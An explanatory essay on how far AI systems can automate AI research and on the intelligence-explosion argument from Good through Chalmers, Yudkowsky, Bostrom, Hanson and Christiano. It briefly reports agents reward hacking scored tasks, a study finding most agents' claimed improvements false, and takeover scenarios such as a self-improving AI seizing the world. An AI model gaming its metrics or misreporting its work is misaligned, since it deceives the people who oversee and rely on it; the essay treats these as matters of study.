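# Can AI systems conduct research on their own? The evidence, and the intelligence-explosion argument that makes it a milestone

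## What it means for an AI system to do research on its own

AI research automation means having AI systems do some or all of the work of AI research and development. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in November 2026, describes companies whose AI systems already write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects the systems also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. People have long asked whether AI could do that work too. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. The research threshold is the point at which AI systems can do all of AI research without people. Judging how close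 that point is requires knowing what the research consists of.

### One project, six stages

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It lists six kinds of work in AI research, drawn from a small interview study: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying what others have done. A single project is easier to follow if studying others' work counts as part of choosing a question and building the experiment is a separate stage.

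Suppose a student is training a small language model (a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text) to add numbers. She wonders whether it would learn better if the easy sums came first.

To choose that question, she had to think of it, find out whether anyone had answered it, and decide that the answer was worth two weeks of her time. An AI system could have listed fifty candidate questions in a minute and might have helped rank them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases beating human experts. It is harder to predict whether any of the fifty questions is worth two weeks, because an idea can score well on a test without leading to an interesting answer.

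The next step is to design the experiment. Two copies of the same model will train on the same sums, one in order of difficulty and the other in random order, and then both will take a test of new sums. The student must decide what "easy" means (fewer digits? less carrying?) and how often to repeat the comparison so that a chance difference isn't mistaken for a real one. An agent can draft all this, and the student can check it in ten minutes.

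Building means writing the program that generates the sums, sorts them, trains both copies and marks the test. Toner and colleagues found that AI was most valuable to researchers in this kind of engineering work, especially coding.

Running the experiment uses compute, or processing power. For a project this small, running it means starting the program and waiting. Large experiments need someone to spread the work over many machines, watch for failures and sometimes intervene partway through. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes software that takes an AI system through this stage in four steps. The system tests whether the idea works at all, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes components one at a time to see what each contributed. Each experiment can run for at most an hour, and the last two steps end when the compute budget runs out.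 The software records each attempt's code, any error message, running time and scores, and marks the attempt as buggy or sound.

Suppose the easy-first copy gets 84 percent of the test right and the other copy 81. Analysis means finding out why. The gap could be luck, or some test sums could have slipped into the training set. Perhaps the whole gain came from short sums while long ones got worse, which would be a better finding than the one the student was looking for and would make her return to the design stage. This work takes research judgement, the skill of choosing questions, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to give up a line of work. The last stage is communicating the result, including plots and an account of what failed. Current systems can do this passably too, which is one reason a finished paper is weak evidence that the earlier stages went well.

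### Agents, scaffolds and two sorts of task

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a code runner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent adapts as it works through steps with uncertain outcomes, and needs little or no human oversight. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a work routine. When the model writes a command to start training, the scaffold runs it, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold can improve the result without any change to the model.

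Much of the evidence about research agents comes from scored tasks, which are research tasks whose success is measured by a metric chosen in advance. The addition project becomes a scored task if the student tells the agent to get the highest test accuracy it can by tomorrow morning. In *ResearchGym* (2026), each task takes its metric from a published paper, and a grading program computes the score from the files the agent leaves behind. To compare different tasks, the benchmark divides that score by the score of a reference solution that the agent never sees, so an agent that reaches 72 where the reference reaches 90 gets 0.8. Scored tasks are open to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, for example by copying the test answers into the training set.

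In open-ended research, the researcher must choose the method, the measure of success and often the question itself along the way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 100 tasks based on real papers, 30 with a computable target and 70 without. In those 70, the agent gets no signal from its environment about whether it is making progress. The tasks with a target all extend earlier work to new conditions, improve on it slightly or correct its method. Tasks that reconcile conflicting findings, explain a mechanism or overturn a consensus appear only among the open-ended ones, so even a perfect record on scored tasks would leave whole kinds of research untested. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) treats the gap between performance on closed questions and on open-ended research as the main constraint on autonomous science today, ahead of the models' raw ability.

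### Helping, doing, running, choosing

"AI did the research" can describe four quite different arrangements.

In the mildest case, a student runs her own project and asks an AI model to explain an error message or draw a graph. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls such a system a scientific assistant, which supports research under close human direction.

AI can also complete an assigned task. The student designs an experiment, and an agent builds it, runs it and returns a table of scores.

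Running a whole project is a larger step, in which the student supplies the question and the agent returns a finished study. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes an arrangement close to this. The person provides an idea, goals, measures, constraints and a list of approaches that have already failed. The agent works for hours or days without waiting for instructions between experiments, under standing rules such as changing one variable at a time and doing a quick check before a full test. The guide warns that the agent may stick with an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail.

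Finally, an AI system can also choose what to work on. For example, an agent might decide that the order of training examples deserves study without anyone mentioning addition. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a model for mathematics and search, uses this ability to distinguish full autonomy from high autonomy. On its scale, a highly autonomous system plans and executes everything within objectives that people set, while a fully autonomous one also finds the objectives.

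Impressive results are a poor guide to how much of the research an AI system did on its own. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, led to a database of more than 200 million predicted structures. But King argues that this kind of prediction is not scientific autonomy, because people define the problem, select the training data and specify what counts as success.

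Rating systems on a numbered scale is also difficult. The AI Scientist, a program from 2024, goes from an idea through experiments to a written paper and a simulated review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, while *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts it at level 2 on a scale with the same range. Both ratings are defensible. The higher one is based on how the program operates, with results feeding back into the next step, and the lower one on who has the authority to accept the findings, which was still a person. Even when everyone agrees on the scale, a single grade can mislead because a system's level can vary by task. In the *ZGCM-1* ratings, experimentation and deployment reach level 4 of 5, but the design of model architectures and learning algorithms is at level 2. OpenAI uses job titles instead of numbers. According to the Chinese-language writer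 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the company announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which presumably does not choose what the laboratory works on, with a fully automated AI researcher to follow by March 2028.

### Why AI research is a special case

Proving a theorem, finding a drug and training a better language model are all research, and an AI system might be good at one and poor at another. King's group built Adam, a robot scientist that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised its confidence in each hypothesis. Adam made real discoveries, but knowing more about yeast does not make a robot better at research.

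AI research differs from other research because it can produce systems that do more of it. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves AI and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. AISI uses the term more narrowly, for a loop that needs no human intervention. AI research also differs in that many of its experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent needs no laboratory to do them. Chan and colleagues note that a company could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, day and night, for as long as it had the compute.

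How much of AI research the loop covers depends on how the field is defined. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better hardware, so by their definition an agent that writes excellent training code does only part of the work. Participants in their workshop also disagreed about whether a system able to automate AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it self-evident that it would be, while others expected each new field to require its own costly round of data collection and trial and error.

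### Three claims that can come apart

Discussions of the research threshold tend to conflate three claims. The first is that AI systems can do research alone, and the second is that this would speed up AI progress. The third and strongest is that the speed-up would be a discontinuity, an abrupt jump in the pace of progress much larger than the earlier trend would predict.

Four scenarios from Toner and colleagues' workshop show how some of the three claims can hold without the others. In the "explosion" scenario, all three hold. AI takes over a growing share of the work, and its boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and then a thousandfold, as each gain speeds up the next. In the "fizzle" scenario, AI also takes over a growing share of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.

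Another scenario is named after Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about the limited benefit of speeding up only part of a process. In this scenario, AI automates coding and running experiments, for example, but cannot come up with new research programmes. If those automated tasks took 60 percent of a project's time and AI made them instantaneous, the remaining 40 percent would limit the speedup to 2.5 times. Progress would speed up without AI doing research alone. In the "expanding pie" scenario, progress may be very rapid, yet people remain central because each advance creates a need for some new kind of work that AI cannot yet do.

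A speed-up can be large without being abrupt. A tenfold speed-up spread over twenty years would transform the field, but too gradually for anyone to date it to a particular month.

### The kinds of evidence and their weak points

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that AI systems write | A system can connect all the stages | A paper can look sound and be wrong |
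| Solutions to open problems | The result is new, and others can check it | People often pick the problem, and failures may go unreported |
| Scored tasks | Repeatable comparisons between systems, or with people | They cover only work with a number attached |
| Tests of open-ended research | Judgement over a whole project | Few cases, and grading needs experts |
| Self-improvement experiments | Whether one round of improvement helps the next | The loop may cover only a small part of AI research |
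| Companies' internal data | Real use in real research | The company decides what to release |
| Safety-policy thresholds | What developers would treat as dangerous | They are definitions, not measurements |
| Forecasts | What informed people expect, and why | They rest on assumptions that are hard to test |

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, rank the conclusions an evaluation can support, from output that merely looks plausible up to a genuine scientific contribution. Most of the evaluations they classify establish that a system produced a correct result on a defined task, which is near the bottom of that range. Scores on such tasks also depend on what counts as success and how many attempts the system gets. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote programs that ran properly 92.2 percent of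 the time but solved the task only 32.4 percent of the time, counting the best of three attempts. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview reached medal standard in 16.9 percent of single attempts, but when given eight attempts, it did so at least once 34.1 percent of the time. Newer models have long since outperformed both.

An agent's own account of its work deserves particular suspicion. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the improvements agents claimed in 119 runs on 12 tasks with the results in the logs. Only 16 to 29 percent of the claimed improvements were real.

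The evidence is also uneven. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, find existing evidence that AI can do software engineering, create datasets and optimise a defined measure, but they identify whole research projects as the obvious gap. Testing AI on whole projects is laborious, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) produced only two case studies. It took its questions from unpublished conference submissions, so that agents could not have seen the answers, and had the original authors review what the agents wrote.

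Data from inside the companies would be better evidence of speed, but outsiders depend almost entirely on what the companies volunteer, and Toner and colleagues observe that a company may share selectively to attract investment. For example, Anthropic commissioned a recent report from the evaluation organisation METR and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. As Salvaggio recounts, METR judged that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as would earlier have taken two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty".

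Another problem is that forecasters with opposite expectations can often fit the same observation to their views. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a limit on its general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the mouse.

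## Good's argument and its later versions

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good argued that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The famous version of the argument came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963.

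### What the 1965 paper contains

Good's paper opens with the sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He barely defends this claim. A few pages later, he says that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve social problems as well as create them. He cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and proposes valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he is less sure of its value than the opening suggests, adding that it could be positive or negative, since the machine might also make people redundant.

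Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

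Later writers often leave out that proviso. Two of the best-known later treatments, by the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quote the passage but stop just before it. The omission makes Good seem to promise that the machine will take care of everything, when his promise depends on a condition that he doesn't say how to meet. He also expects the machine itself to supply the method of control.

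Good makes this argument in three sentences of a paper that runs to more than fifty pages. They appear in a section of about four pages on what such a machine would be worth and how people might build it. Most of the rest of the paper is about brains, memory and meaning. The longest section, at around twenty pages, develops a theory of "subassemblies", Good's modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that thoughts correspond to groups of brain cells that fire together. Other sections discuss how people recall a name, how a library might index documents by probability, and how a machine could store what a sentence means. Good's expectation that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a huge artificial neural network that learned partly from reward and punishment has aged well, though his idea that tiny radio transmitters might connect its artificial neurons has not.

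Good spends little time on objections to the intelligence explosion. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent, or far more intelligent than any genius. He gives no calculation to support this.

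In his conclusions, which he described as mainly his own opinions, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of how hard the machine would be to build, but not against his inference about what would happen once it existed.

### The argument in numbered steps

Good's three sentences leave out much of the argument. The version below fills in the missing parts, and it depends most on the premises in italics.

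1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. *Designing machines is one of the activities at which it surpasses them.*
3. So it can design a better machine than any person could, and therefore a better machine than itself, since people designed it.
4. *Better designers make proportionally better designs, so the gains do not shrink from one generation of machines to the next.*
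5. *Nothing else limits the pace: no step has to wait for something that greater intelligence cannot hurry.*
6. So machine intelligence rises rapidly to levels far above the human one.

Machine design, the subject of the second premise, is the only part of Good's definition that the argument uses. The premise looks trivial because the definition covers every intellectual activity. But a machine that was good only at designing machines might start an explosion, while one that beat everyone at chess, law and poetry but was poor at designing machines would not. The premise also treats design as purely mental, although in practice designers build and test things and find out that they were wrong.

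Good never states the fourth premise, but his argument depends on it. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself. After 25 generations, the latest machine is almost eleven times as capable as the first. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Each machine still improves on the last, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Both cases satisfy the first three premises, but only the first case resembles an explosion.

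Even steady gains aren't enough for an explosion without the fifth premise. At 10 percent a generation, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. That is less than a year if each generation takes a week, but about half a century if each takes a year because new machines need new chips or a long round of experiments. Few people would call the slower case an explosion, though it would still transform the world.

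### How soon, and how fast

Good gave no timetable for what would follow the first machine, but Ray Solomonoff tried to calculate one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His milestones ran from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which he took as the start of modern AI, to a machine many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists. He placed what he called a critical point between them, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. He knew that early attempts at this had failed. The General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had not improved its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had succeeded on several kinds of problem but had not devised good rules of thumb for itself.

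Solomonoff's calculation starts from the price of computing, which at the time halved about every four years. He assumes this rate depends on the number of computer scientists. Machines as capable as human scientists would add to that number, and once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two years. As computing got cheaper, there would be more artificial scientists, who would bring the price down faster still. In the calculation, the number of artificial scientists reaches infinity at a definite date.

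The date depends only weakly on spending. If a year's budget at the starting price buys artificial scientists equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the loop rather than from spending. Solomonoff guessed that the starting conditions might hold about forty years after he wrote, or around 2025, with infinity about 11 years later.

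He didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he settled for growth of at least a hundredfold. Even that requires new technologies to keep cutting the price of computing, and he admitted that his only basis for expecting this was "a faith based on performance of the past". His equations also leave out anything that might slow the artificial scientists down, so they depend on the fifth premise.

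Solomonoff mainly described an explosion of speed and numbers. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers separates this from an explosion of intelligence and notes that either could happen without the other. He quotes a 1996 version from Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once AI systems are the designers and run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling well before the series was complete. Yudkowsky later disowned the estimate.

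In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that thinking faster amounts to thinking better. He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The distinction matters for AI research because copying an automated researcher a million times produces more work of the same quality. The copies might still design something better than themselves, as human researchers hope to do, but the intelligence-explosion argument then depends on their doing so.

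Vinge added that the pace of progress would itself change. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He expected greater-than-human minds to outpace people by a similar margin, and to create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He used "singularity" for the point past which he thought people would have to discard their existing models of the future. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and as of December 2026 the later date has not passed.

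Vinge also thought that Good had left out the most disturbing part. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

### Whether better designers make better designs

Chalmers restated Good's paragraph as an argument whose premises can be disputed one by one. He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will come soon after that. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

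His dates are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thought years would not be unreasonable for the later steps. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people make the first AI by a method that is easy to extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software has the same problem, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent. If a system comes from a learning algorithm, its makers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thought that some extendible method would probably be available if AI was possible at all. People have since built AI systems by training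 large neural networks, which is an extendible method.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Chalmers identified its crucial assumption as the fourth premise in the list above, which he named the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for some type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to get from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers didn't claim that it holds for every possible system or indefinitely.

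The argument could fail because intelligence has an upper limit close to the human level, though it would be odd if evolution had stopped there. People might also not be clever enough to take the first step. Chalmers considered diminishing returns, as when each gain is half the one before, perhaps the most serious of these structural obstacles. He answered that small differences in ability can have very large effects on what someone designs. Alan Turing, for example, helped bring about the computer with a brain not so different from that of an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

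That reply is suggestive but not strong. Turing worked when the computer was ready to be invented, and a later Turing might find the remaining problems harder. The meaning of "proportionate" also depends on the scale. Chalmers points out that an argument that works on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore asks for a measure that matches people's intuitions, which is reasonable but leaves room for dispute.

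Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need "intelligence" at all, which is his most useful point for anyone interested in automated research. It needs only a self-amplifying ability, one that makes a system better at creating systems with even more of that ability. He suggests programming ability as a candidate. An explosion in programming ability matters to everyone else only if other abilities rise with it, or if a superb programmer can build systems that have them. He regards how strongly these abilities are correlated as an open question. He also notes that the loop could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, as long as it was good enough at improving itself.

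Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recasts the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. An AI system puts mental work into improving itself, for example through better algorithms, faster computers or more of them. The improvements let it do more mental work, which it can reinvest. Yudkowsky calls the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and argues that the whole dispute depends on how large they are.

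Yudkowsky sets out a case for low returns that he doesn't himself accept. In many problems the number of possible solutions grows exponentially, so each further step in performance takes many times more effort than the last. If the gain is the logarithm (to base 10) of the work put in, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the work to 1,003 and the gain to 3.0013, so the feedback loop exists but adds almost nothing. Chess offers some support for this picture, since a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power to keep adding the same number of rating points. But Yudkowsky also observes that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware.

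His first argument for high returns comes from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains don't seem to have become steeply harder for natural selection to improve as they got better. He admits that this is very oversimplified, and a process that selects genes over a million years may be a poor guide to the difficulties that engineers will face. His other argument concerns growth over the past two centuries and the ten thousand years before them. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain or faster neurons. Growth under those conditions is therefore weak evidence about a designer that can rework its own mind. This is a fair objection to simply extending old trends, but it doesn't establish that the new growth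 would be explosive.

### What else could set the pace

Chalmers's version covers the fifth premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". A nuclear war or a shortage of resources could prevent an explosion even if the proportionality thesis were true. So could a decision by people or AI systems not to build the next system. Chalmers thought that such failures of motivation were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. When he discussed actively preventing an explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would probably not try, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

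Treating shortages as defeaters makes the argument look tidier than it is, because a shortage of compute would be a normal condition of AI research, not an outside interruption like a war. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that resource limits could count either as circumstances that block an ability or as signs that the ability was never there. The choice of label makes little difference to whether automated research would cause an explosion, which depends on how much each round of improvement has to wait for.

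To show how much waiting matters, Yudkowsky uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction could sustain itself, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, and the behavior of uranium isn't evidence about minds. But the example shows that how much each round returns is separate from how long a round takes, though the two are easy to confuse.

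An AI system that improves by rewriting its own code or renting more servers could go through many rounds of improvement quickly, while one that needed a new chip factory for each improvement would progress slowly, even if each gain were large. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the quick improvements make the system capable enough that, by the time they run out, it can invent faster ways to make hardware.

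Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts these considerations into a single formula. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, the rate of change in intelligence equals "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is true by definition, and Bostrom gives no unit for intelligence, so it can't predict anything by itself. It does show that the two sides must disagree about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system improves. If effort grows in proportion to the system's ability and recalcitrance stays the same, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also doubles whenever ability doubles, the rate of improvement stays constant.

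Bostrom expected effort to increase, first because human-level AI would attract money and talent, and then because the system would do more and more of the work itself. He also thought that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low. A single missing insight might be holding back an otherwise ready system, a machine could quickly read what people have written, and its owners could buy more hardware. He concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, although decades or longer remained possible.

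The guide's author found the case for low recalcitrance weak, and part of the criticism has since proved correct. A commenter below the guide asked why a system would reach human level without having already read most of the internet on the way. Developers of language models do use up the written record early, and they spend heavily on hardware throughout, so neither remains available to drive a sudden spurt at the end. The argument for a fast transition then depends mainly on growth in effort, and therefore on how much of that effort comes from the AI itself.

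### Why full automation is the threshold

Bostrom calls the turning point the crossover, after which a system improves mainly through its own work rather than other people's. Before then, better AI helps its makers a little, but afterwards the AI is its own main developer, so improving it also makes it better at improving itself.

The reading-group guide illustrates how weak the effect is beforehand. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. Nobody would notice a feedback loop this small. If Google's products instead did nearly everything its employees depend on, a 10 percent improvement to them all might make the employees almost 10 percent more productive, and the loop would start to matter.

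Good had a similar stage in mind. He expected that, until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, people and computers working closely together would perform the best intellectual feats, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He hoped that their successes would attract large grants. He did not call this stage an explosion, since the people in the partnership would stay as they were. Vinge described a case in which people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, so hardware would stop improving and the runaway would not start.

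By Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI automates 99 percent of the work in a research project, the project can go at most a hundred times as fast, however good the AI becomes at those tasks. Near that limit, improvements in AI stop speeding up the next ones. Every improvement can keep speeding up the next only if AI takes over the final 1 percent too. People who accept Good's argument therefore regard full automation as different in kind from better tools.

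These versions of the argument place the threshold at different points. Bostrom's crossover requires the system to do most of the improving, which could happen while people still had important jobs. Vinge thought that people closely joined to computers might reach superhuman intelligence more easily than AI alone, so his threshold doesn't require removing people. A hundredfold speed-up at 99 percent automation would already be extraordinary. If automation increased gradually, the last step might come after years of accelerating progress, which is hard to reconcile with a single dramatic threshold.

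Removing people also doesn't remove every delay. The final 1 percent may be time spent waiting for an experiment to finish on a limited supply of chips, and a smarter researcher can shorten that wait only by finding a way to use fewer or smaller experiments. Critics of a sudden jump, including Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano, and David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, have focused on Good's two unstated premises, that the gains don't shrink and that nothing else delays them.

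## Objections to a sudden jump

Between June and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM". The two later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which also covers a live 2011 debate. There Yudkowsky called Hanson the strongest critic of the idea by about an order of magnitude.

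### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson objected to a scenario that Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team finds some deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and within weeks the AI goes from unnoticed to able to take over the world. Good's argument seems to allow this because it compares the machine with the cleverest individual, but no individual builds AI alone. Hanson argues that a machine that designs better than any person still has to outdo an industry whose members buy, copy and build on one another's improvements. He is therefore disputing Good's step from a machine that designs better than any person to one that can design a machine better than itself.

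Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or swap. He had mostly seen variations on a few old architectures in AI research. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it, the whole sector might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead of the others. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a million times, but Hanson guessed that going from unimportant to world-dominating meant a factor of more than 10²⁰, or over sixty doublings.

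Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold, enough to reach nanotechnology, which would bring further growth. He added that his argument would work just as well if the rise took two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.

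Yudkowsky pointed to the flaws in human thinking as evidence that large improvements were within reach. He thought scientists spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas that the mental work behind their key insights could go at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Hanson's argument was stronger, because spotting a fault is much easier than fixing it.

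Yudkowsky's strongest reply was that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave one another behind than to argue that AIs as a group won't leave people behind. Hanson's objection has little force against fast growth across the whole AI sector, which he did not intend it to rule out. He thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition sometime in the next century in which, over several years, world economic growth would become a hundred or a thousand times faster.

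Hanson argued from earlier revolutions that no single project would dominate. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it didn't take over the world. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking new land and through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after their debate that year, Hanson added that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that powerful, wide-ranging ones are rare. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson played down this result, saying that contrarians usually win such debates.

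Language models have since improved largely in the way Hanson described. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. Yet the transformer, the network design behind both models, was a simple idea, and much of the gain came from using far more compute. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the pace. Yudkowsky later wrote that AI had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. As late as 2014, Hanson wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries".

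The sector also looks less open than Hanson imagined. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that accepts self-improvement but rejects a fast takeoff, describes two or perhaps three labs consolidating into an oligopoly that has the best models and the resources to build the next ones. An intelligence explosion inside one of these companies would be less local than one in a basement, but far more local than the Industrial Revolution.

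### Weaker researchers first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that progress would already have sped up by the time AI could do all of AI research. Good's first ultraintelligent machine, by contrast, seems to arrive in a world that otherwise works much as before. Christiano makes two claims: a worse version of something is easier to build, and a slightly worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact. So before any system can do all of AI research, somebody will have one that does nearly all of it, or does all of it less well, and will put it to work.

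Christiano suggested distinguishing a gradual takeoff from a sudden one by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Hanson puts the current doubling time at about fifteen years. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so people would have plenty of notice that something unusual was happening, though perhaps little time to respond.

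A gradual takeoff can still be very fast. Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argues that the world changes sooner if weaker systems are already useful. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay reports the researcher Tom Davidson's prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems will follow within another year.

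The history of technology mostly supports Christiano. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate. If a score had been rising by 5 points a year and a new system added 50, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts considers large discontinuities extremely rare across all technologies. It has found no convincing argument that AI will be different, though it regards the question as open.

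Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to gradual progress. A bomb with slightly too little uranium produces no nuclear explosion, rather than a slightly smaller one, and AI research might also have a critical mass. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for one. He observes that people and chimpanzees share 95 percent of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can do, which could mean that intelligence becomes far more powerful once a final component is in place. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages have had time to accumulate many differences.

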